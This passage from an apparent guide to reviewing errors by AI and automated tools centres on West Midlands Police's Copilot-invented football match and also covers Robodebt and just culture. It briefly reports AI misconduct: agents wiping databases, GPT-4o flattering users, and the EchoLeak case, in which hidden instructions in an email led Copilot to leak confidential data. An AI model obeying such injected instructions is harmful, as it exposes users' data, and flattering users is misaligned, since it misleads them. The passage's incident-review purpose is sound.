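NASA also had a written design standard, and engineers recorded each departure from it. Many organisations that use language models have never set a standard for the models' output. This is arguably worse than normalised deviance, because they cannot tell how far they have drifted. Rehberger gives examples of models wiping a database and formatting hard drives, but he does not measure how checking declined at any company. His essay is more a plausible warning than evidence of how common the drift is.

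### Skipped checks and near misses

People's working practices also drift, usually with less of a record. *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm* (Acord, 2025), written for the US Army's safety centre, describes how soldiers pass their shortcuts on to newcomers, who learn the job by watching them. Newcomers take the shortcuts to be how the unit does the work, and eventually nobody remembers the correct rule.

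When analysts check fewer outputs, many more errors can get through before anyone notices. Suppose a tool makes errors in 5 per cent of its outputs, and analysts catch 80 per cent of the errors in the outputs they check. If they check nine outputs in ten, 1.4 per cent of all outputs contain an uncaught error. If they check six in ten, the figure is 2.6 per cent, although the tool is no worse and the analysts are just as careful when they do check.

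A unit can use the tool's logs to detect early that analysts are checking sources less often. A manager might chart the share of claims for which the analyst opened the source, and treat a fall from 95 to 70 per cent as a deviation even if the error rate looks normal. This measure is useful only while analysts have no reason to fake it. If a manager uses it to rank staff, analysts will open sources without reading them.

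Acord recommends correcting every departure promptly, however minor, and also wants staff to feel safe reporting mistakes. These aims can conflict, so it is usually better to ask first why someone took a shortcut. Analysts may skip a check because it takes ten minutes and never finds anything, or keep a private spreadsheet because the tool loses their notes. The manager can then restore the step, give people time for it, or test a shorter procedure and formally adopt it. Leaving the written rule in place while everyone ignores it is the worst choice, because staff learn that other rules are optional too.

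A near miss lets an organisation learn about an error without suffering the harm. Every shuttle that came back with a damaged O-ring was a near miss, but NASA counted it as a successful flight. To avoid this mistake, a unit should judge each near miss by what would have happened if the last person to look had not noticed the error. An analyst who notices a wrong name during the required check has shown that the check works, but if a colleague spots the name while passing the desk, the check has failed and only luck prevented the harm.

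An error report should take two or three minutes to write. It should give the tool's output and version, the error, and how someone caught it. Anonymous reports, which Acord suggests, may encourage people who fear blame to come forward, but nobody can ask the writer a follow-up question. A small unit could instead let staff report to someone outside their chain of command who keeps their names private.

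The random audit is a better guide to how often the tool is wrong than the number of near-miss reports. A unit that files 40 reports a month may simply trust its managers more than one that files two, and a sudden fall may mean that people have given up reporting. The reports are valuable for their details. At the Mayo Clinic, the cause of the failures became clear only when the team looked at many cases together. Someone should therefore read all the reports once a month, group them by type of error and material, and tell each person who filed one what it led to.

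## Reviewing an incident

When an error gets past everyone and does harm, somebody has to find out how it arose and why the safeguards did not stop it. An incident review is a structured inquiry into those two questions. Reviewers should collect facts before they look for explanations, because records disappear within weeks and people who start with an explanation tend to find facts that fit it. The work has five steps:

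1. Preserve the prompts, the tool's full output, the model version, every draft and everyone's notes.
2. Build a timeline of what happened and of when each person learned about it.
3. Identify each safeguard that could have caught the error, and establish whether anyone used it.
4. Ask why each step made sense to the person who took it.
5. Find the conditions that would produce the same error again with other people in the same posts.

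The errors of West Midlands Police in 2025 make a good worked example because two official inquiries have published dated findings. The force recommended barring supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November. It later defended the ban in a written report that included a nonexistent match against West Ham United, generated by Microsoft's Copilot. Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, sent his preliminary findings to the home secretary on 14 January (*Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, 2026). The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), published on 22 February, added evidence about the use of Copilot.

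### Saving the records

The best list of what to keep comes from Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They wrote it for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser, but most of it suits any language model. It has three parts:

- Activity logs hold everything that went into the model and came out of it: the standing instructions, the user's prompt, any web pages or documents it read, its written reasoning and its answer, all with times.
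- System documentation gives the exact version, the settings and a log of recent changes.
- Tool information covers what each connected tool could do, what it returned and any errors.

Prompts often contain private information, so Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted log in the incident report and keeping the full log for investigators who ask for it.

The reviewer has to move quickly because records may not be kept for long. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and stores nothing under its agreements with some approved customers. Copilot's rules may differ, but under a 30-day rule the record of a search in early October 2025 would have been gone by early November, before the committee first asked the force about AI on 1 December. On the day an error comes to light, someone should tell the organisation's administrators and the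 supplier to stop deleting anything connected with it, including browser histories and old drafts.

West Midlands Police lost an important record, possibly through ordinary tidying. On 1 October one of its officers met by video with the Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, when there was serious disorder. Nobody recorded the meeting. The officer told inspectors that he took notes by hand, turned them into an email and then disposed of the notes.

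When the Dutch police later disputed the force's account, Cooke could not establish what they had said. The force had recorded a Dutch deployment of about 2,000 officers, but the Dutch commanders told his inspectors it was 1,200. The notes might have shown whether someone misheard the number or changed it while writing the email. Cooke might also have used them to test a suggestion by the chief constable, Craig Guildford, that politicians had pressed the Dutch police to change their story. By contrast, Cooke had recordings of the October meetings at which the force argued for the ban, so he could say exactly which claims officers had made there.

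### The timeline in Birmingham

The decision formally belonged to the city council, which acts on the advice of a safety advisory group of police, council and other bodies. When British police forces run large events, a gold commander sets the strategy, a silver commander plans how to carry it out, and several bronze commanders each run one function, such as intelligence.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
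|---|---|
| 1 October | An officer speaks to the Dutch police |
| 7 October | The silver commander briefs the advisory group, with no material inaccuracy |
| 8 October | The gold commander recommends that the group review whether away fans should attend |
| 9 October | The group's chair asks for a clearer rationale |
| 10 October | The gold commander replies with a letter that contains errors about Amsterdam |
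| 16 October | Officers brief the group again without repeating those errors, and it advises Aston Villa to give Maccabi's fans no tickets |
| 24 October | The group reconsiders, using a written police report that repeats the letter's errors and adds others, including the West Ham match |

The invented match cannot have caused the decision of 16 October, because it first reached the group eight days later. It could at most have helped to keep the ban in place. The chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" on 24 October, so the group was free to change its mind. Even then, one line about an old fixture probably had little influence compared with several paragraphs on violence in Amsterdam.

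A review can easily link a briefing to the wrong decision. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious allegations against the police, stated in August 2026 that the briefing presented on 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban" the fans. The ban predated that briefing, so the briefing can have underpinned only the decision to keep it.

AI may still have played a part in the first decision. The Home Affairs Committee learned that some of the doubtful claims in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search. The chair had that letter six days before the group gave its advice. Cooke thinks the gold and silver commanders also had the inaccuracies in mind when they settled on their recommendation, although their colleagues did not repeat them aloud on 16 October.

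The evidence that AI changed the outcome is weak. On 8 October the national football policing unit told the Home Office that the group's working assumption was that the match would have no away fans. The next day the chair asked for the reasons behind a preference the force had already expressed. The letter therefore looks like a justification for a view the force had largely formed. But nobody has published the date of the AI search, which could have helped to form that view if it took place before 7 October. On the present evidence, the force would probably have recommended the ban without Copilot.

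### Eight inaccuracies and where they came from

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report. Only two have a published origin of their own.

| Claim in the report | What the inspectors found | Published origin |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match | Copilot |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | They deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris | A "professional assumption", according to the chief constable |
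| More than 200 fans had links to Israel's armed forces | Someone had merged several sources and stated the result as fact | None |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city centre | None |
| These fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter went into a canal, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group | None |
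| They tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports recorded three incidents involving flags | None |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver, and other vehicles suffered damage | None |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing | None |

The committee later saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. It did not list those claims, but it noted that senior officers had repeated the false information at its hearing, and it cited in a footnote the exchange about the 500 to 600 fans, the links to the armed forces and the river. Copilot therefore probably generated some of those three claims. Nobody has reported any link between AI and the claims about taxi drivers, flags or injured officers, and the figure of 5,000 seems to come from a person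 confusing two matches.

Apart from the West Ham match, all the errors make the disorder seem larger or Maccabi's fans more dangerous. If each error had been equally likely to go in either direction, all seven would go in the same direction only about one time in 64. That calculation is rough, because Cooke described only some of the inaccuracies and several come from a single passage. But listing errors by direction takes a reviewer ten minutes and can help distinguish carelessness, which should produce errors in both directions, from a shared belief about the answer.

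Cooke found that confirmation bias about the fans' behaviour had influenced both the content of the force's assessments and how strongly it worded them. The official Dutch reports, which the force said it had assessed, stated that the person in the canal was a Maccabi supporter. The force therefore had the correct information but reported the opposite, much as the US military held an accurate note about the school in Minab.

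The way the force gathered information made the bias hard to correct. It consulted only the Dutch police, although other forces abroad had dealt with Maccabi's fans more recently. It heard from many local people who opposed the match, but did not meet representatives of Birmingham's Jewish community until after it had recommended the ban. Its contact at a national Jewish security charity had warned that he did not speak for the local community. The committee thought local Jewish residents might have offered a different view of the fans.

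The bias also affected what the force left out. In early September it had received high-confidence intelligence of tension in Birmingham, including a call for people to "arm themselves" before the match. This danger to the visitors would have been a serious argument for restricting the match in some way, but officers concentrated on the danger from the visitors. Cooke and the committee both accepted that the match was high-risk, so a reviewer shouldn't conclude from the bad evidence that the police had no good evidence.

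### Leveson's CAST method

Leveson's theory treats safety as a problem of control, and she developed a method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) for applying it to reviews. The reviewer first defines the loss, the hazard that led to it and the constraint that should have prevented it. The reviewer then draws the control structure, a diagram of who could direct or check whom and what information came back. For each person or body in the diagram, the reviewer asks what they were supposed to do, what they did, what they believed and what in their situation explains it. Next, the reviewer looks for weaknesses in the whole structure, such as poor communication, time pressure or gradual change in working practice. The review ends with recommendations, each with someone assigned to follow it up.

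In Birmingham, the loss was that a public body relied on false evidence when it reconsidered an exceptional restriction, and that many people, especially local Jewish residents, stopped trusting the force. The hazard was an assessment containing claims that nobody had checked. A suitable constraint would be that the force releases no factual claim until someone other than its author has traced it to a source. The middle columns of the table below follow the two inquiries. The last column lists possible explanations that a reviewer would have to test in interviews.

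| Who | Expected control | What happened | Why it may have made sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Open the source behind each claim | Copilot's claims went into the force's papers | The answer looked like a routine fact |
| Intelligence structure | Validate material before use | Some of the report bypassed it | The silver commander's own team already had the planning file |
| Silver commander | Compile an accurate and balanced report | The report exaggerated the fans' part in the disorder | There was about a week to write it, amid public criticism |
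| Senior officers | Challenge the draft | They approved it | It agreed with what they already thought |
| Advisory group | Question the police evidence | It asked for more detail but accepted the advice | Members rely on the police to assess risk |
| Police and crime commissioner | Hold the chief constable to account | He declared himself satisfied with the chief's confidence in the intelligence | Much of his information came from the force |

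The force had a dedicated intelligence structure to guard against this kind of error, but Cooke found that some of the report's material had not passed through it, and that the bronze commander for intelligence had taken no part in preparing the report. As a result, the force did not properly validate everything it relied on. Better training for the intelligence staff would not have helped, because they never saw that material. Officers also failed to remove sensitive intelligence from the report before giving it to the advisory group, and somebody then leaked it to the press. An intelligence commander would probably have noticed that problem too.

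The deadlines also deserve attention. On 9 October the chair asked for a clearer rationale, and the gold commander's letter arrived the next day. Aston Villa asked for the following meeting to be moved earlier, which left less time to consult local people. The chair wanted the later report to be "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", but it seems nobody asked how long it would take to write.

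The inquiries explain the failure outside the force somewhat differently. The committee criticised the advisory group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence when the events in Amsterdam were on public record. Cooke emphasised that the police sent an unusually large and senior delegation and argued so forcefully that members had little choice. Both are probably right. A group without its own analysts can still ask to see the source of a claim, but its members are less likely to ask when several senior officers have just vouched for it. The commissioner's response was odder, because at the hearing on 1 December he quoted at length from the official Dutch report, which contradicted the force, and in the same session said he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence.

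### The chief constable's denials

CAST also examines the information that travels upwards, which in this case was repeatedly wrong. On 1 December 2025 the committee asked Guildford whether the West Ham match had come from an AI search. He said it had not, and blamed "social media scraping". On 6 January he told members that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. He gave Cooke's inspectors a similar answer, but another interviewee told them that someone had used Copilot, and called the result "an AI hallucination". On 12 January Guildford wrote to the committee to correct the record and apologise, saying he had believed his answers and had relied on advice.

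The committee accepted that he had not misled it on purpose. It had evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had told him about it before the January hearing, although others in the force knew by then. It still criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because he'd had five weeks to find out after the first question. He has since retired.

The first lesson for an ordinary reviewer is to interview the person who did the search before interviewing the head of the organisation, who can only pass on what others have reported. The second is to ask "What did you type, where did you type it, and what came back?" rather than "Did you use AI?" Many search engines now put an AI-written answer above the links, so someone can truthfully report a Google search and still have copied a sentence from a language model.

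It also matters that the use was unauthorised, because staff who break a rule against a tool have a reason to keep quiet about it. The force could have had a clear policy and still not known how often its staff used Copilot.

### The framework for AI agents

CAST is less helpful in explaining why a language model wrote a particular sentence. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes into three kinds. One kind, system factors, comes from how the developer built the tool, including its training data, training methods, standing instructions and the software around the model. These factors can be hard for even the developer to identify. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI thought that several changes that had each seemed beneficial might have combined to cause the problem.

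Contextual factors are specific to one occasion: how the user worded the task, which tools worked and what information the model found. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-service agent that normally looks up a buyer's past orders. When a limit on the number of requests blocks the lookup, the agent gives generic advice instead. A reviewer who saw only the advice might blame the model, but could find the blocked request in the log.

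Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible course of action or carry it out. Ezell and colleagues stress that these labels describe visible behaviour and do not imply that the software thinks as people do. A model's written reasoning can help to identify these errors, but it doesn't always accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

Applied to the West Ham match, the framework suggests several explanations and the record that would test each one.

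| Kind of factor | Possible explanation | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model tends to supply a plausible match when it finds none | Model version, and the answers to many similar questions |
| Context | The question assumed that Maccabi had recently played in Britain | The exact prompt |
| Context | The search returned a page that was wrong or about another club | The pages the model read |
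| Cognitive | The model combined details from two real matches | The full answer with its citations |

Neither inquiry published any of these records, so it is still unclear which explanation is right. If the prompt was at fault, a short lesson on asking neutral questions might help, but only the supplier can change the model's tendency to fill gaps.

Ezell and colleagues met the same obstacle in their own example, EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers discovered in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Public information was enough to suggest a factor of each kind, but not to show whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for a request from its user or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

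Public databases of AI incidents rarely show why a system failed, because they depend on news articles and voluntary reports. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two accidents with the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A coarse classification would treat these as the same kind of failure. Similarly, an agency that records its own errors only as "hallucination" would not distinguish an invented match from a real match with the wrong date.

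The framework was designed for agents and its categories describe the tool, so they do not cover an analyst who pastes an answer into a report or a commander who approves it. A review of an analysis tool therefore needs the framework to examine the step from prompt to output and CAST to examine everything the organisation did afterwards.

### Reviews that stop at one cause

Root-cause analysis is a family of methods in which reviewers work backwards from an event by repeatedly asking why it happened. Done well, it can uncover several causes at different levels. Ezell and colleagues describe a scheme from aviation that requires this by classifying causes as unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, poor supervision and organisational influences. In a busy office, though, reviewers often stop at the first answer that someone can act on, usually a person or a technical fault.

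A review of that kind would have finished quickly in Birmingham. It could have concluded that an employee used an unauthorised tool and failed to check the answer, or that Copilot hallucinated. Either conclusion would miss a lot, as the rough test of imagining another tool or another analyst shows. Without Copilot, the West Ham match and some claims about Amsterdam would not have appeared. The figure of 5,000 officers, the exaggerated injuries, the destroyed notes, the unredacted intelligence and the late consultation would probably remain. The report would still have bypassed the intelligence structure with a different employee.

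CAST, however, takes much longer and produces a long list of contributing factors without showing which mattered most. Two reviewers may draw different control structures for the same organisation. It can also spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels obliged to change anything. Cooke's inspectors gathered about 200 documents and held 20 interviews for a preliminary letter, and a small analytic unit could not do that for every wrong date. A sensible rule is to use the full method only for errors that did serious harm or have happened before, and to spend an hour on the same questions for a near miss.

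Reviewers can stop at one cause when a fault is isolated and easy to confirm, such as a broken database connection. If the same error returns after the repair, the finding was incomplete.

A conduct investigation is designed to focus on individuals, so it shouldn't also serve as the incident review. Cooke made this distinction when he said he was inspecting the force's effectiveness, not investigating individual officers. By 26 August 2026 the IOPC had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and notified five people that it was investigating their conduct. It saw an indication of possible gross misconduct by three of them: Guildford, a senior officer and a member of staff. The member of staff allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer, and it said disciplinary proceedings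 would not necessarily follow.

### When the error cannot be reproduced

Microsoft reported that it could not reproduce the West Ham error. A reviewer should first ask what the attempt involved, because a failure to reproduce the error doesn't show that it never happened. A fair test needs the original prompt, the same model version and settings, and the same web pages, because Copilot's answer depends on what its search finds. By January 2026 the model or the pages could easily have changed. Press reports about the invented match had also appeared by then, and Copilot's search could have found the right answer in them.

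Even with perfect records, a few reruns without an error prove little. An error that occurs in one run in 20 has about a 36 per cent chance of not appearing in 20 reruns, so the reviewer should record the number of reruns.

The reviewer cannot determine the mechanism but can still establish that the event occurred. The evidence here is the false sentence in the report, an interviewee's account and the chief constable's written correction. A fair entry in the incident log would be "false output confirmed by the force, prompt not published, cause in the model unknown".

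The next step is to test how often the tool makes this kind of error, beyond the single instance. The reviewer could ask the current version 200 questions about the last British match of various foreign clubs, including clubs that have never played in Britain, and count the answers that invent a match. If there are six, the tool invents a match in about 3 per cent of such answers, regardless of what happened in October. If there are none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5 per cent for questions of this type.

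The organisation's part of the failure is much easier to reproduce than the model's. A manager can insert a false fixture into an old report and see whether the usual checkers object. In Birmingham this would have been more informative than repeating the Copilot searches. A quick look at a fixture list would have exposed the model's one-sentence error, but the most senior level of the force approved the report before it went to the advisory group.

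### Hindsight

People who know how an event turned out find it hard to judge what others should have foreseen. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known historical events and asked how likely various outcomes had been. Those who had been told the real outcome rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is therefore not enough to remove this bias.

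The sentence about the West Ham match stands out to people reading the Birmingham report today because they know the match was invented. In October 2025 it looked like a routine background detail in a long document about riots and protests. The invented match is now so well known that it also distracts from errors that probably mattered more, such as the claim about people in the river.

Reviewers can also overcorrect by treating an exaggerated claim as baseless. The committee wrote that no evidence supported the idea that Maccabi's fans posed a particular risk to local Muslim communities. Cooke, who was just as critical of the force, found evidence that fans in Amsterdam had targeted Muslims and pro-Palestinians as individuals. The two statements are compatible, but a reader who saw only the first might think the police had invented the problem.

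Several habits reduce the distortion:

- The timeline should have a column for what each person could have known on that date, with a document to support every entry.
- Interviewers should ask people to describe the day in order, and hold back questions about the error until they have finished.
- Someone should check ten of the organisation's other reports that caused no trouble. If four of them also contain claims that nobody can trace, the author of the notorious one was following normal practice.

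Cooke planned fieldwork in six other police forces, which could provide a comparison of this sort on a larger scale.

A criticism made in hindsight is still fair if it rests on a warning that people had at the time, because it doesn't depend on knowing how the affair ended. The police had the Dutch reports before they wrote their own. The security charity's representative told them in advance that a ban would feel like an attack on the Jewish community. The committee asked the chief constable directly about AI five weeks before he gave the second wrong answer.

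### What would produce the error again

The final step is to look for conditions that would remain if the people and the software changed. In Birmingham there were at least four. The force stated a preference and then looked for evidence to support it. A commander could send an assessment to an outside body without passing it through the intelligence structure. The report did not link each claim to a source, so a reader could not tell which statements were facts from the Dutch police, which were assumptions and which came from Copilot. The body that received the report depended on the police for nearly all its information about risk.

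A rushed officer in the same position could have copied a false claim from a supporters' website, and the same people would have approved it. Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026) reported in March that the force's use of Copilot was still temporarily suspended. The suspension removes one source of false claims but does not change the four conditions.

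The inspectorate published its final report on 4 September 2026. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate called for a government review of public safety at events and made 36 further recommendations, including quality checks on intelligence that staff prepare with AI. Most of the inspection concerned how forces and advisory groups across England and Wales handle events. The inspectors found that training and guidance did not adequately prepare police commanders to work with these groups, which suggests at least some of the conditions in Birmingham exist elsewhere.

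## Assigning responsibility and reporting failures

An organisation's rules about who is responsible for errors affect how many it learns about. People who expect to be blamed for an error often don't report it, because they could lose a job or a contract.

In the watchlist case, everyone involved in the wrongful detention could offer a defence. The vendor's software matched the record correctly, and its contract left the checking to the force. The buyers tested the tool before accepting it. The manager told analysts in writing to verify every match, but the analyst had three minutes for each one. These defences could all be true, but if the force accepts them all, nobody has to repair the program that failed to copy deletions.

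Blaming a single party has a different drawback, because it changes what that party reports.

| Who takes the blame | What they tend to report | What they tend to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Misuse by customers | Faults in the software, unless the contract requires notice |
| Buyer | Faults in the software | Tests it skipped and warnings it received |
| Manager | Staff who broke the procedure | Quotas that made the procedure impossible |
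| Analyst | Errors that someone else will find anyway | Near misses, shortcuts and unapproved tools |

Each party should be responsible for what it can change. The vendor is responsible for the model and for telling customers about its faults, the manager for providing enough time and staff for checking, and the analyst for doing the checks that this time allows. One named senior officer should be responsible for the whole tool, including anything not assigned to the others. In the watchlist case, this would include the copying program.

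### The moral crumple zone

If nobody divides responsibility in advance, it tends to fall on the last person to touch the system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The person in it takes the blame for an automated system that he or she barely controlled. Memex's *Moral crumple zones* quotes Elish as writing that the arrangement "protects the integrity of the technological system" at the expense of the nearest operator. University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’* attributes the problem to control having spread across many people while law and custom still place responsibility on one person.

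The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand after the system fired automatically in 2003 fits the description well.

A more difficult example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because its safety driver may have been a convenient target for blame but still deserved some of it. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and accident investigators criticised its supervision of drivers. But the driver had been looking at a phone and could have braked. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

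A reviewer can judge whether a person had real control over a decision by asking what that person could have done with the information, time and authority available. An analyst with an hour and a link to the source had real control, but one with 20 seconds and only a score did not, even if the procedure described that analyst as the final check.

Managers can also blame the software instead of a person. This suits everyone involved, because no one has to be disciplined and the vendor can promise an update.

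### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long an organisation can continue an automated error after people have pointed it out. The scheme used no machine learning, and its central fault was arithmetic that a clerk could have done on paper, so officials could not claim that the system was too complex to understand.

The Department of Human Services designed the Robodebt scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that the minister for social services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. A pilot began that year.

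A recipient's benefit depended on their earnings each fortnight, but the tax office often held only a yearly total. The scheme spread that total evenly over 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department claimed a debt.

Suppose a student earns nothing from July to December and claims benefits, then stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight from January to June. The year's income is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Based on the average, the student appears to have been overpaid by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The department would claim $5,850, although the student owes nothing.

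Income averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by the social policy professor Peter Whiteford in The Conversation, points out that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. Students are especially unlikely to, because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide.

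Before Robodebt, a mismatch with the tax records gave staff a reason to investigate, for instance by asking an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the department cut much of that work and in effect treated a mismatch as proof of a debt. Recipients then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The department raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is an average of roughly $4,000 each. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

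Officials had warnings from before the scheme began:

| When | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging did not fit the law | Told the cabinet that the scheme needed no new legislation |
| End of 2016 | The scheme faced heavy public criticism | Defended it and carried on |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members rejected debts based on averaging | Did not appeal, so the rulings stayed out of public view |
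| 2017 | The ombudsman investigated | Gave a misleading account of the legal position |
| 2018 | An outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful | Left the advice as a draft |

Whiteford also gave a warning in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking the department could not possibly be doing what it was in fact doing. The government did not stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019, when it was facing defeat in court.

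Part of the explanation is that the government had already counted the expected savings in its budget, so anyone who questioned the method also risked a budget shortfall. Responsibility was also split between one department that looked after social security law and another that ran the scheme, so each could treat legality as the other's concern. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found it remarkable how little interest officials had taken in whether the scheme was legal. In the preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, she calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

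The department's handling of complaints also hid the pattern. When someone successfully challenged a debt, the department cancelled only that debt and treated the dispute as over, although each ruling against averaging was evidence of a general fault. An agency can avoid this by sending every successful challenge to the officer responsible for the tool, who must then say in writing how many other cases the same fault affects.

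The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day the report was released. The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports that the commission's 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decisions. In 2024, about ten years after the first warning, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 officials, including two former department heads, had breached the code of conduct 97 times. It could not punish those who had already left the service.

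### The presumption that computers work

The Robodebt scheme made people disprove a computer's calculations. A criminal defendant in England and Wales can face a similar task, because courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

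Until 2000, prosecutors had to prove that a computer was operating properly before they could use its records, as the Ministry of Justice explains. The Post Office wanted the rule removed. In a reply to a 1995 consultation, which Computer Weekly found, it called the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". The Post Office later prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, using shortfalls that appeared in its Horizon accounting system. In December 2019 a High Court judge concluded that software errors could have caused such shortfalls.

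According to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*, a defendant in principle needs only a little evidence to rebut the presumption. The prosecution must then prove that the record is reliable. But the evidence the defendant needs is usually in error logs that the defendant has never seen and may not know about.

The presumption that computer evidence is reliable has survived an attempt to abolish it. The government ran a call for evidence from January to April 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a new rule in the House of Lords in March 2026. It would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. Lord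 Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the Horizon victims, was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt but said that this would leave an "absurdity" in place, according to the same record.

Officials then drafted changes to the hearsay rules that would encourage prosecutors to meet conditions already in the law. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that the committee approved the draft for consultation with interested peers and discussed the severe consequences of making prosecutors prove, in every case, that a computer had worked. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, left the hearsay rules unchanged.

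The committee's worry is reasonable, since almost every prosecution now includes a phone record or a time stamp. Chakrabarti's amendment largely addressed this by requiring proof only after a reasonable challenge. Arbuthnot also cited a letter in which the minister described stricter rules in France, Germany and India, where the courts still function.

A court needs to know whether a language model's statement is true. Presuming, or even proving, that the software was running correctly does not establish that. A model can invent a football match while working normally, so an expert would find no fault.

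### Discipline, blame-free reporting and just culture

In June 2026 Derbyshire Constabulary confirmed that one of its officers was under criminal investigation for allegedly perverting the course of justice by using AI systems to create evidential material in a number of cases. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported that the force had taken the officer off frontline duties and was working with prosecutors, but had made no arrests. The force had not published details of the alleged conduct, and the allegation has not been proven.

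The case for discipline is strongest for allegations of deliberate fabrication. Courts depend on police officers' honesty, and a defendant may go to prison because of a false statement. If a force treated fabrication as a learning opportunity, honest officers and the public would have reason to object. A known penalty may also deter people tempted to cheat.

Punishment does much less to prevent mistakes that people don't know they are making. As Reason argued, fear of punishment also stops staff from reporting near misses. Dorset Police found no disciplinary proceedings for misuse of AI between January 2023 and May 2026. That could mean that nobody misused it, that nobody looked, or that managers dealt with cases informally, and a count of disciplinary cases can't show which.

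Blame-free reporting removes the fear of punishment, and it suits near misses particularly well. But a promise never to punish anyone would also protect an analyst who repeatedly ignored warnings, and people harmed by an error may reasonably feel that the organisation has excused itself.

Just culture is an attempt to keep the benefits of both. The organisation promises not to punish honest errors, and states in advance that it will punish recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing. Aviation has used the idea for decades, and EU law on reporting aviation incidents includes a definition of it. For an analytic unit, the distinctions might look like this:

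| What the analyst did | Judgement | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the source but misread a date | Honest error | Fix the display or the procedure |
| Skipped the check, as most of the office does to meet a quota | Accepted shortcut | Change the quota, then insist on the check |
| Skipped it before an arrest, with ample time and after a reminder | Recklessness | Discipline |
| Invented a source | Deliberate falsification | Discipline and possible prosecution |

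A common test, much like the one for an organisational cause, is whether a colleague with similar training would probably have done the same.

On this approach, the details of the Derbyshire allegation matter a great deal. The phrase "create evidential material" could mean that an officer asked a model to tidy up a statement based on genuine notes, or that the officer had it write an account of events nobody witnessed. Only the second is plainly fabrication. The force would also need to know whether the officer had received any instruction about AI.

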